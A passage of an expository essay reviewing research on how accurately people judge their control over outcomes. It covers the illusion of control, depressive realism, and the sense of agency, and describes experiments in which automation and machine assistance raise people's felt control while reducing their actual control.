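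A mathematical model shows how such a belief could stop a sensible person from trying. In *Psychiatry*, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan treat helplessness as a prior belief, held before any evidence, that repeating an action will give unpredictable results. In their example, a slot machine has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. A new machine could pay anything from 1 to 5, so its expected payout is 3.

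With one pull left, the familiar machine is the better choice. With several pulls left, the choice depends on how much control the player believes they have. Someone who expects each machine to be consistent should try the new one, because if it pays 5 they can keep using it. Someone who expects every pull to be random gains nothing from a lucky first result, so they stay with the old machine. Both players reason correctly from their beliefs, but only the one who tries the new machine can discover whether it is better. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* applies similar reasoning to getting out of bed, which takes effort and may not prevent the troubles of the day.

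Huys and colleagues tested the model on 15 people with depression and 17 healthy people, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The payouts were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People with higher hopelessness scores on a questionnaire tended to choose as if the machines were unpredictable. This link was much stronger in the second half, when participants had more control. The researchers compare it to the behaviour of the yoked animals.

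The groups were small, and the depressed participants were older and unpaid. The researchers adjusted for age and found the same pattern among the depressed participants alone, so the difference in pay doesn't explain it. They did not test people who moved from reliable machines to erratic ones, which a full comparison with the animal experiments would require.

Their definition of control is also narrower than empowerment. It uses only one of the two terms in mutual information, the uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. If a lamp always stays on, pressing its dead button has a perfectly predictable result, so the lamp looks controllable by this definition even though the button's capacity is zero. Huys and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose the simplest version for mathematical convenience. Huys and Dayan published a longer treatment, *A Bayesian Formulation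 of Behavioral Control*, in 2009.

Beliefs about control may affect thinking as well as action. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, by Lieder, Goodman and Huys, presents a model in which the more control a person believes they have, the more mental effort a decision merits. Someone who underestimates their control might therefore never work out which option is best, and telling them that their choices matter might not be enough to restore their usable control.

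### The stop button nobody pressed

People can also benefit from control without exercising it. In a well-known experiment, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed students to bursts of loud noise and told some of them that they could stop it with a switch. *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating* (Klein, Faraday and Quigley, 2004) reports that people in this line of research performed worse, gave up sooner and tolerated less frustration after the noise ended, but that these effects were weaker if they had believed they could control the noise. According to Squash Magazine's *Will's World Control* (2011), a popular retelling, almost none of the students with a switch used it.

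If the switch worked, these students had one bit of empowerment over the noise, because they could have stopped it or let it continue. Leaving the switch alone doesn't reduce that figure, since empowerment counts only what a person could do, as Salge and colleagues stress. However, a record of what these students actually did would look much like a record of the students who had no switch.

The benefit must have come mainly from what the students believed, since hardly any of them found out whether the switch worked. A disconnected switch should have helped their later performance just as much, as long as nobody tried it. Their subjective empowerment would then have been one bit and their objective empowerment zero.

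Even belief in control may not fully explain the weaker after-effects. Klein and colleagues report that they were also weaker when the noise was predictable. Knowing when a noise will come gives the listener no influence over it, so both empowerment figures would be zero. Better performance after stress therefore doesn't by itself show that people had control, or even that they thought they did.

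## How accurately people judge their control over outcomes

People can usually tell a button that works from one that doesn't, but they tend to report some control when they have none and too little when they have a lot. For decades psychologists mainly studied the tendency to overestimate control, because many of their experiments gave people no control at all.

### Lottery tickets and a green light

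Research on the illusion of control began with games of chance. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting success more confidently than the odds justify. She predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement, would produce it in games of chance.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes two of Langer's lottery studies. In the better-known one, office workers paid $1 for a ticket, a card showing a football player. Langer let 27 of them choose a card and gave each of the other 26 a card matching one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. Choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

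In the other study, participants did not choose their tickets. Some learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

In four experiments published in 1979, Alloy and Abramson varied how much a button affected a green light and asked students to judge their control over it. When the button had no effect, students without depression overestimated their control if the light came on often or if they wanted it to come on. They also underestimated their actual control when the outcome was unwelcome. Depressed students judged more accurately, a result that became known as depressive realism.

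Stefan and David pooled later experiments in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013). The average effect of the factors thought to cause the illusion was 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to such a factor would score higher than about 73% of people who were not. But the experiments measured very different things, and Stefan and David suggest they may not all concern the same phenomenon.

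Langer's ticket prices are hard to interpret. A high price could mean that the owner expects to win, likes the player on the card, or would hate to see a ticket they had given up win the draw. Asking people directly about control raises a different problem. A ticket buyer who claims some control is not clearly mistaken because, like the child with the two closed hands, they can change the result even though they can't steer it. They would clearly be mistaken to expect to win more often than other people.

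### Does choosing create the illusion?

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. The researchers initially expected choice to have a robust effect. In the first nine experiments, some participants chose among options with equal prospects (lottery numbers, roulette colours or identical-looking chocolates), and others received one at random. Those who chose were no more confident of winning, bet no more money and did not expect to enjoy their chocolate more than those who didn't.

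To check that their measures could detect an effect, the researchers ran a lottery in which choice sometimes helped. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20 cents.

A small difference did appear when the researchers asked people to estimate probabilities. In a lottery where one of three boxes held a prize, people who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance of winning, and people who did not choose gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and her co-authors thought some people might have favoured a particular box before they chose it.

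Suppose a quarter of people believe one of the three boxes has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, the believers all take their favourite, and people's average estimate for their own box is 37.5%. If a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the believers get their favourite, and the average is 33.3%. The choosers look more optimistic even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

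In the last two experiments, the researchers asked some people for estimates before they had a box. A third of them in one experiment and 26% in the other already gave unequal odds, despite being told that the boxes had equal chances. Choosing didn't strengthen these beliefs. The average estimate for the box a person thought most likely was 39.9% beforehand and 38.4% after choosing in the first of these experiments, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the second. This test is limited, however, because choosers' estimates for their own boxes were not significantly higher than non-choosers' in either experiment, which left little effect to explain.

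In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those assigned a box and 20.7% of those asked beforehand. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence that an effect is absent, supported the conclusion that choosing made no difference. People with more superstitious beliefs or more symptoms of problem gambling were more likely to give unequal odds.

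Kühberger and three colleagues had already failed to reproduce this kind of result in four experiments in 1995, as *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts. Clark and Wohl still defend part of Langer's argument. Real lottery players pick birthdays because those numbers feel special, and avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because it seems unlikely to win. These players hold false beliefs about a game of chance, and choosing their own numbers lets them act on those beliefs.

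Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice, and other sources of the illusion of control may have more reliable effects. Langer identified one such source, a run of early wins, in separate work. In a later online replication, people who won more often at the start of a series of coin tosses rated themselves better at predicting them, although the effect was smaller than in the original study.

### Frequent success

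Success later in a task also affects people's ratings of their control. Cobbs, in a dissertation comparing people with and without depression, concluded that participants based their estimates on how often they succeeded rather than on how much their actions affected the outcome. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines that let players bet on several lines at once, which brings more frequent small wins without changing the overall rate of return. A player who judges control by success would feel more in control with each added line.

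Some of these ratings may be more reasonable than they seem. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes work by Msetfi and colleagues in which people without depression overrated their control only when the light came on often and there were long gaps between trials. During a gap, participants can't press the button and the light stays off. If they count that time as evidence, they will get a different ΔP from the experimenter's.

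If the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials with a press and 15 of 20 without, ΔP (the probability of light with a press minus the probability without one) is zero. Counting the 40 gaps between trials as occasions with no press and no light lowers the probability of light without a press from 15/20 to 15/60, so ΔP becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. For a light that comes on in only 5 of 20 trials of each kind, counting the gaps gives 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. A person who counted this way would give higher ratings for the frequent light and would describe their whole experience correctly. They would still be wrong to conclude that the button works, since they never had the chance to press it during a gap.

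### Why tasks with no control can only show overestimation

When people have no control over an outcome and rate their control from 0 to 100, they can only err by overestimating it. Even random mistakes will therefore look like an illusion of control.

In a hypothetical example, five people rate their control on a scale from 0 to 100, and their private estimates are off by −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 points. If their true control is 50, the errors cancel and the average rating is 50. If their true control is zero, the two lowest estimates become zeros, so the ratings are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, and the average is 6. At full control, estimates above 100 become 100, and the average is 94. A scale from −100 to +100, which allows for negative control, would let errors around zero cancel.

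*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) tested how accurately people judge their control, including when they have a lot of it. Participants judged how much their mouse clicks changed the colour of a screen, as Collins (2016) describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly but don't always overestimate it.

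Statisticians call this pattern regression towards the middle. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, likewise begin their account of over- and underestimation with people's imperfect information. Someone with unclear evidence does well to combine it with what they would have guessed anyway:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior guess

Here w is the weight people give to the evidence, between 0 and 1. If w is 0.7, the prior guess is 50, and the evidence on average matches the true level, then estimates average 15 for true control of 0, about 26 for 15, and about 75 for 85. The rule would also give 85 for full control, but people judged full control accurately. They may have relied almost entirely on the evidence there, because a click that works every time leaves little doubt.

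The 2011 paper's data call for some caution. Don Moore states that his co-author Francesca Gino handled all the data files for the paper. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for their joint papers. Moore never had access to the raw data, but he reports a direct replication of Study 2 with largely the same results. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

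*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* also failed to reproduce one of Gino's findings about ethical judgments, although a failed replication is not evidence of misconduct. Cobbs also found that people overestimated low control and underestimated high control, so the case for regression does not depend on Gino's data alone.

### Sensitivity and bias

An average rating can't show whether people fail to recognise control or merely lean towards claiming it. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing situations with and without control. The hit rate, H, is how often people report control when they have it. The false alarm rate, F, is how often they report it when they don't. The standard formulas are:

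Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people report control equally often whether or not they have it. A negative c means they lean towards reporting control, and a positive c means they lean towards reporting no control.

*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) applied these measures to the sense of agency, the momentary feeling of causing something. The 48 participants made circular movements with a hand they couldn't see while watching a dot on a screen. In half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and in the rest the computer replayed a movement from an earlier trial. After each trial, participants said whether they had controlled the dot.

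The average hit rate was 0.88 and the average false alarm rate was 0.36. These averages give a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.41. Yon and colleagues report mean values of 1.24 and −0.71, and set out their exact calculations in a supplement. On both sets of values, people could tell the two kinds of trial apart but leaned towards claiming control.

Comparing these average rates with those of a more cautious, hypothetical person shows why both measures are needed:

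| | Reports control when they have it | Reports control when they don't | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rates in the dot task | 88% | 36% | 1.53 | −0.41 |
| Hypothetical cautious person | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |

The cautious person is no better at detecting control, but would seem much more accurate in an experiment where there was none. They would be wrong only 10% of the time, compared with 36% for someone answering at the dot-task rates. If control were always present, the cautious person would be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 12%.

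### When the errors may be reasonable

People may lean towards claiming control without having an inflated view of themselves. Everyone in the dot task drew roughly the same circle at the same speed, so a replayed movement sometimes matched the participant's own by chance. Yon and colleagues measured the match on each trial and found that people reported control more often when it was closer. They then simulated answers based on each person's sensitivity to the match, without adding any general tendency to claim control. The simulated answers still leaned towards "in control", with an average c of −0.22.

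That is less than a third of the bias in the real answers. A second model, which treated each decision as evidence building up to a threshold, did better. Its false alarm rates explained 66.5% of the differences in bias between participants. Adding false alarm rates from a version in which people could start out closer to the "in control" threshold raised the figure only to 66.9%. High percentages are to be expected, because the researchers calculated bias partly from the same false alarms that they fitted the models to. The tiny improvement is better evidence that a general belief in one's own powers was not needed. Yon and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which shows that chance matches can produce the illusion but not that they always do.

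Luck can mislead people in the button task too. If a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a person presses the button, and the person presses on 20 of 40 trials, the ΔP they experience will typically be about 0.14 above or below zero. Someone who sees +0.14 has some evidence of control and can't know that it is luck. But luck produces negative values just as often, and the typical deviation is the same when the light comes on only 25% of the time. Chance alone doesn't explain why people rate their control higher when the light comes on more often.

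Gossner and Steiner (2018) argue in *On the cost of misperception* that overestimating control can be the best use of an imperfect memory. In their model, a person learns the probability p that they are someone whose choices matter a lot. They can store a number other than p in memory, and they later recall it with a random error that they can't remove. They then choose whichever option looks best given the number they recall.

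A faulty memory does harm only if it changes the person's choice, which is most likely when two options are almost equally good. Options tend to differ more for people whose choices matter a lot, so near-ties are rarer at high values of p. Recalling a number that is too high therefore leads to fewer bad choices than recalling one that is too low by the same amount. Storing a number slightly above p makes overestimates more common and underestimates less common.

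Gossner and Steiner write the average loss from recalling q instead of p as:

L(p, q) = ∫ v″(s) (s − p) ds, taken from p to q

Here v(p) is the average payoff for someone who remembers p correctly. Its second derivative, v″, is large at beliefs where close calls are common and a lot depends on them. In one numerical version of the model, the part of the payoff that depends on control varies as much as the rest of the payoff for the low-control type, and three times that much for the high-control type. If p is 0.5, recalling it as 0.3 then reduces the average payoff about 1.9 times as much as recalling it as 0.7.

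The argument depends on the choices a person usually faces. A habit that works well in most of life could lose people money in a casino, where the games are designed to favor the house. The model also predicts an upward bias at almost every value of p, so it doesn't readily explain why people underestimate their control when they have a lot of it. Finally, the model shows that such a memory would be useful, but it doesn't show that people have one.

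### Are depressed people more realistic?

Alloy and Abramson's depressed students seemed free of the illusion, but later research found a much weaker pattern. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found a small overall effect in favour of depressive realism (d = −0.07). People with depressive symptoms were too positive by 0.14 standard deviations, and people without them by 0.29. In studies that had an objective standard of accuracy, the overall effect was only −0.03.

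In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev and colleagues (2022) repeated a version of the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students. Two groups had no control over the light, which came on a quarter of the time for one and three quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms made people less prone to the illusion of control. In the online sample, people with more symptoms overestimated their control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, though anxiety may have been responsible.

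Alloy disputed the result in an interview in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*. She said that the team had recreated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and had asked for judgments throughout the task instead of at the end. She also pointed out that people without depression showed no illusion in the new study. This is a serious objection, because the study could not show depression reducing an illusion that was absent. It also means that the illusion did not appear in an experiment closely modeled on one of those that made it famous.

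The newest and largest review, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), gives the original idea some support. It combined 130 articles covering 33,043 people and found that depression went with slightly less accurate judgment overall (g = 0.09, on a scale similar to d), but that depressive realism was more likely in tasks about control or contingency. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 contingency studies (1,167 participants) also found that depressed people were more accurate. *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, the university's account of the new review in Asia Research News, goes too far when it describes people in a depressive mood as understanding that they had absolutely no control. The 2012 averages suggest that they usually lean towards optimism too, though less than other people do.

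People may be more accurate in a task with no control simply because they are cautious, like the hypothetical person in the table. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports evidence for this. Patients with major depression were less likely than other people to overestimate their control when they had none, but they underestimated it when they had some. They gave lower ratings when they had no control largely because they believed they had received fewer rewards. Other clinical results don't show even that advantage. Cobbs found that patients were no more accurate than anyone else, and *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that patients had a robust illusion of control.

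How often people press the button may also partly explain why depressed people give lower ratings of their control, according to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. Their accuracy would then come from having seen more trials without a press rather than from a more realistic outlook.

### Working back from a rating to real control

To interpret a report of control, we need to know how common real control is in situations like the one described. The table below applies the hit and false alarm rates from the dot task to three hypothetical settings.

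| Situations in which people really have control | "In control" reports that are correct | "Not in control" reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% | 37% |

Most people who report having control are wrong when real control is rare, as are most people who report lacking it when control is common. In the middle row, one answer carries 0.22 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether the person had control. These figures assume that people would answer the same way in every setting, but participants in the dot task knew they would have control in half the trials and might have answered differently otherwise.

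Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 contain more detail, but regression towards the middle shrinks the differences between them. With the weights used earlier, if true control fell from 85 to 15, the average rating would fall from about 75 to 26, a drop of about 49 points instead of 70.

A change in how often people succeed could hide the loss of control entirely. With the correcting device in the earlier lamp example, someone who always pressed would succeed more often, and would rate their control higher if they judged it by their success. To treat a difference between two groups' ratings as a difference in control, an analyst would at least need to know that both groups had succeeded about equally often and had seen what happened when they did nothing.

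## How the feeling of control arises, and what machine help does to it

The sense of agency draws on several kinds of evidence, including people's own movements and how things turn out, so success raises people's ratings of their control. A machine that corrects mistakes can improve the outcome without people noticing its help, so they may feel more in control even though they now have less control.

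### Predicting the result of a movement

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, describe the comparator model as the dominant explanation of the sense of agency in recent decades. It has four steps:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles, for example to press a key.
2. It uses a copy of that command to predict what the person will see, hear and feel.
3. It compares the prediction with the sensations that actually arrive.
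4. If they match, the person feels that they caused the event. A mismatch weakens the feeling, and a large enough mismatch removes it.

The model explains why people can't tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch and cancels much of the sensation, which it can't do for someone else's touch. Researchers have also used the model to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements. If the brain predicts badly, a person's own actions won't seem to match its predictions.

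The model also fits the effect of delays. In Wen, Yamashita and Asama's *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (2016), 18 students steered a moving dot with two keys and rated their control from 1 to 9. The average was 6.91 when the dot responded after 100 milliseconds, 5.72 after 400 and 3.97 after 700, although every key press took effect in all three cases. Some of that drop may come from how people use rating scales. According to the 2019 review, people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them.

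The feeling of control over objects outside the body is harder to explain with the model. Drivers with steering assistance can't predict exactly how the car will move, yet they may still feel in control if it goes where they intended. Wen and colleagues suggest that the important comparison in such cases is between intention and result.

### Control over someone else's hands

People can feel some control over a movement even when they have sent no command to their muscles. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked participants to stand still and watch themselves in a mirror while a helper stood behind them, arms outstretched, and made a series of movements. Participants who heard an instruction describing each movement in advance reported some control over the helper's hands (recounted in Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015, *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*). Researchers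 call this vicarious agency.

Wegner argued that people infer they caused an action when they had a thought just before it (priority), the action fitted the thought (consistency), and nothing else seemed to have caused the action (exclusivity). The instructions met the first two conditions by supplying a suitable thought at the right moment. Exclusivity matters most for machine help, because people won't see a machine as a cause if they don't notice it.

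People also infer control from success. Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene had participants use a mouse to catch falling Xs and avoid Os. In a "magic" condition, the game counted near misses as catches. Participants rated their control higher when they scored higher, even when they knew that much of the improvement came from outside. The 2015 paper calls this goal-directed inference: people who are in control should reach their goal, so people who reach it conclude that they were in control. This conclusion may be wrong, since luck or help can also bring success. But success is still some evidence of control if people who have control succeed more often.

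### Combining the evidence

Cue integration is the theory that the brain combines all these clues and gives the most weight to the most reliable. *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a 2012 review by James Moore and Paul Fletcher, presents the sense of agency as the result of a Bayesian calculation, which updates an initial belief in the light of evidence. If the clues are independent, the calculation for someone steering a dot is:

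odds of control after the evidence = odds before × strength of the movement clue × strength of the success clue

A clue's strength is how many times more likely the clue is if the person has control than if they don't. A clue with a strength of 1 is useless.

Suppose someone starts with even odds, and the dot seems to move as they intended. If it responds quickly, that match might be 9 times likelier with control than without. If it responds slowly, the person can't easily connect movements to key presses, and the match might be only 1.2 times likelier. Suppose also that reaching the goal is twice as likely with control, and missing it half as likely. These invented figures give the following probabilities of being in control:

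| | Reached the goal | Missed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 95% | 82% |
| Slow response | 71% | 38% |

Success raises the estimate by 13 percentage points when the dot responds quickly and by 33 when it responds slowly. The theory therefore predicts that help from a machine will increase people's sense of agency most when they find it hard to tell what effect their own actions had.

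### Measuring the feeling with a clock

A rating given after the event records a judgement, which may differ from what the person felt while acting. Many researchers have therefore used an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency for an action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they were.

In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. In one set of trials, they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was. In another, they hear a tone they did not cause and report where the hand was when it sounded. In the remaining trials, pressing the key produces a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they report the time of either the press or the tone. People usually report the press as later, and the tone as earlier, than when each happens alone. Nagai et al. (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation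 on intentional binding*, measured average shifts of 36 milliseconds for the press and 86 for the tone in 48 volunteers, so the 250-millisecond interval seemed about half as long.

Early results suggested that the effect required both an intention and a causal link. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports that the interval between movement and tone seemed longer, not shorter, when researchers triggered the movement with a magnetic pulse to the brain. The binding also disappeared when people believed the movement had not caused the tone.

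Later experiments cast doubt on the role of intention. Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people perceived when they acted and when they didn't. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) reports binding of the same size in both cases. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events, and attributed the effect to how the brain combines sensations and predicts their timing. The question isn't settled. Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated Suzuki's experiment in *Intentional binding* (2024) because they questioned its results.

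Nagai and colleagues' results suggest that the two halves of the effect may have different causes. When an electric current made the participant's finger press the switch, the tone still seemed to come 57 milliseconds early, but the reported time of the press did not shift significantly. When the current only made the skin tingle, without moving the finger, the tone seemed to come 72 milliseconds early. A shift in the tone's perceived time is therefore poor evidence that someone felt they had acted.

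Binding and ratings often disagree as well. A 2026 virtual-reality study, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, tested six conditions and found that the two correlated only for active movements at the shortest delay. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding weakened as people learned a task, although people generally report a stronger sense of agency when they perform better. Ratings have biases too, but they are at least reports of the experience itself, and most experiments on machine help rely on them.

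### Help that ignores mistakes

In a 2015 experiment, Wen, Yamashita and Asama tested computer help that made a task easier but reduced people's control over it. Seventeen students pressed left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the direction of the square, the computer also ignored any key press that would have turned it away. The researchers did not mention this help, but warned the students that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

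In the assisted trials, the computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at a delay of 100 milliseconds, 43.5% at 400 and 50.4% at 700. Only one student noticed. Students rated their control higher with help than without it at the two longer delays, but almost the same at the shortest.

Empowerment changed in the opposite direction. Without help, pressing left, pressing right and doing nothing have three different effects, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at each step. With help, pressing the wrong key has the same effect as doing nothing whenever the dot is heading roughly towards the square, so only 1 bit remains. Because the students wanted to reach the square, they did not miss the lost option. Like the correcting device in the earlier lamp example, the computer removed control over outcomes they weren't trying to produce.

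Wen and colleagues used a statistical model to trace how the help affected ratings of control. The help raised ratings only by improving performance, which they measured by the time and number of key presses each trial took. Delay lowered ratings both directly and by making performance worse. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, students performed at least as well as they did without help at a 100-millisecond delay, but they still rated their control lower.

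Cue integration predicts the unchanged ratings at 100 milliseconds, because students could easily see what each press did. A simpler explanation is that students had no extra success to take credit for, because the help did not significantly improve performance at that delay. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a computer can ignore almost a third of people's commands without lowering their average rating of control.

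### From a little help to full automation

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased the help in steps to find out when people stop feeling in control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a wide bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. At each level, the computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage, so at 90% automation a cursor that would have been 50 pixels off centre appeared 5 pixels off. Under full automation, the cursor followed the centre perfectly, whatever the person did.

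The researchers did not tell participants about the automation and hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so nobody would see it start by itself. The cursor also vanished if a participant stopped moving it for more than a second, which kept people steering even when steering had no effect. After each trial, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. The table compares their control ratings with those they gave for manual steering. The effect size, d, is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person.

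| Automation | Experiment | Control rating compared with manual steering | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | Higher | 0.65 |
| 66% | 1 | No significant difference | 0.39 |
| 80% | 2 | No significant difference | 0.33 |
| 85% | 2 | No significant difference | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2 | No significant difference | 0.26 |
| 95% | 2 | Lower | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1 | Lower | 0.58 |
| 100% | 2 | Lower | 0.64 |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation increased the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeded 90%. More exactly, agency ratings rose above those for manual steering with a modest amount of help, stopped rising after 33%, and fell below the manual level only at 95%. Each experiment had 30 people, too few to rule out small differences in either direction between 66% and 90%. Performance ratings, by contrast, were higher than for manual steering at every level of help, and highest under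 full automation.

How much control people had at 90% automation depends on which outcomes we count. If the joystick's range matched the screen's width of 2,560 pixels, participants steering manually could place the cursor in any of 2,560 columns at a given moment, which is 11.3 bits of empowerment. Automation of 90% would leave them about 256 columns, or 8 bits. But the cursor could then never be more than 256 pixels from the centre of the bar, and the bar always extended at least 270 pixels on each side, so participants could not have moved the cursor off the bar. Their empowerment over whether it stayed on the bar was zero, yet their average rating of control was not significantly lower than for manual steering.

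The comparator model could explain the eventual fall. Participants had practised without automation, so they could roughly predict where the joystick should put the cursor. As automation increased, their real steering became less accurate and the gap between the predicted and displayed positions grew. In the second experiment, larger gaps went with lower control ratings. Ueda and colleagues found this link in an unplanned analysis and had to use the joystick's true output as a stand-in for participants' predictions.

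### A flash that changes nothing

Machines can also increase felt control without improving results. In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, 24 participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle and stop it near a target. In 90 of the 105 trials in each block, the computer stopped the circle and the key had no effect on where it stopped. The researchers told participants that such trials existed, but not which ones they were.

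In one block, the circle briefly turned white after the key press in half of the automatic trials. This flash had nothing to do with braking, but it raised the average control rating from 5.82 to 6.08 on a scale from 0 to 10. In another block, the flash came at random moments and lowered the rating from 5.91 to 5.54. The circle stopped equally close to the target with and without a flash, so differences in performance can't explain these changes.

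The increase was small, about a quarter of the gap between automatic and manual control, since participants in the same block gave an average of 6.80 when they stopped the circle themselves. A second experiment with 24 new people found a somewhat larger rise, from 5.07 to 5.51. When a separate square flashed above the circle instead, the rise was not significant. The flash made no difference in a third experiment, in which participants knew they were always in control. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that the flash works by making people less inclined to credit the machine.

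When there was no flash, participants gave an average rating of almost 6 out of 10 to trials in which the key did not affect where the circle stopped, only about one point less than to trials in which it did. The computer usually stopped the circle nearer the target than participants did, which may have made it easier for them to claim the result as their own.

People whose ratings fell most under automation also gained most from the flash (r = 0.43). Some correlation would appear by chance alone, because the fall and the gain are both calculated by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash. A participant who happened to rate those trials unusually low would seem to have both a large fall and a large gain. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that such signals are most useful for people who feel shut out by automation.

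Nakashima and Kumada suggest that such signals could help keep operators engaged and ready to take over when automation fails. They also warn that feeling in control without having control could make people careless and cause accidents, and that designers could use that feeling to deceive them.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

Some machines act directly on the body. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) attached electrodes to participants' forearms and used a small current to make a finger tap a touchscreen. Participants were trying to tap as soon as a target appeared, which normally took them about a quarter of a second. If the current arrived slightly before they would have moved on their own, they tapped sooner and often still felt that they had done it themselves.

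In the first study, 12 people rated 50 taps each, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The average was 5.13 when the current made them up to 80 milliseconds faster than usual, and 1.89 when the gain was about 160 milliseconds. The researchers fitted a curve to the results. With g as the gain in milliseconds and agency rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is:

agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

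The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 (about half the scale) for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for 160. The average of 5.13 covers all gains from 0 to 80, so it makes the recommended gain of 80 look better than it was. Individual ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than two points.

A second study with 12 new people showed that the feeling depended on whether they were trying to tap. When they relaxed and let the current move the finger, the average rating was only 1.1. When they also tried to tap, the same current at the same moment produced much higher ratings, though still lower than for taps they made entirely by themselves. Trying to tap did not make the movement significantly faster, so the current seems to have set when the finger tapped in both cases.

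Every trial called for a tap, so the machine could never act against the person's decision. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a decision to the task by asking 12 participants to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. When stimulation came at a fixed time, as in the 2019 method, it fired on every trial, and participants could rarely resist it. They responded correctly in 50.4% of trials, about what they would have scored by tapping every time. Their average agency rating was 3.5 out of 7 on green trials and 1.5 on red ones.

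Tanaka and colleagues then tested a device that acts only after the person decides. It detects electrical activity in a muscle just before the finger moves, then stimulates that muscle so that it contracts faster than it would voluntarily. This saved about 23 milliseconds in a simple reaction test. In the task with red and green lights, accuracy rose to 89.2%, and average agency ratings were 5.3 on green trials and 6.1 on red ones.

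Under fixed-time stimulation, the finger moved whatever the person decided, so its movement carried almost no information about the decision. With the newer device, it carried about 0.5 bits per trial, if errors were equally common for both colours. The fixed-time method had also removed the choice not to tap in 2019, but participants had no reason to use that choice, so they had little chance to miss it. Their ratings could be high as long as the machine did what they were already trying to do.

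### When felt control follows the facts

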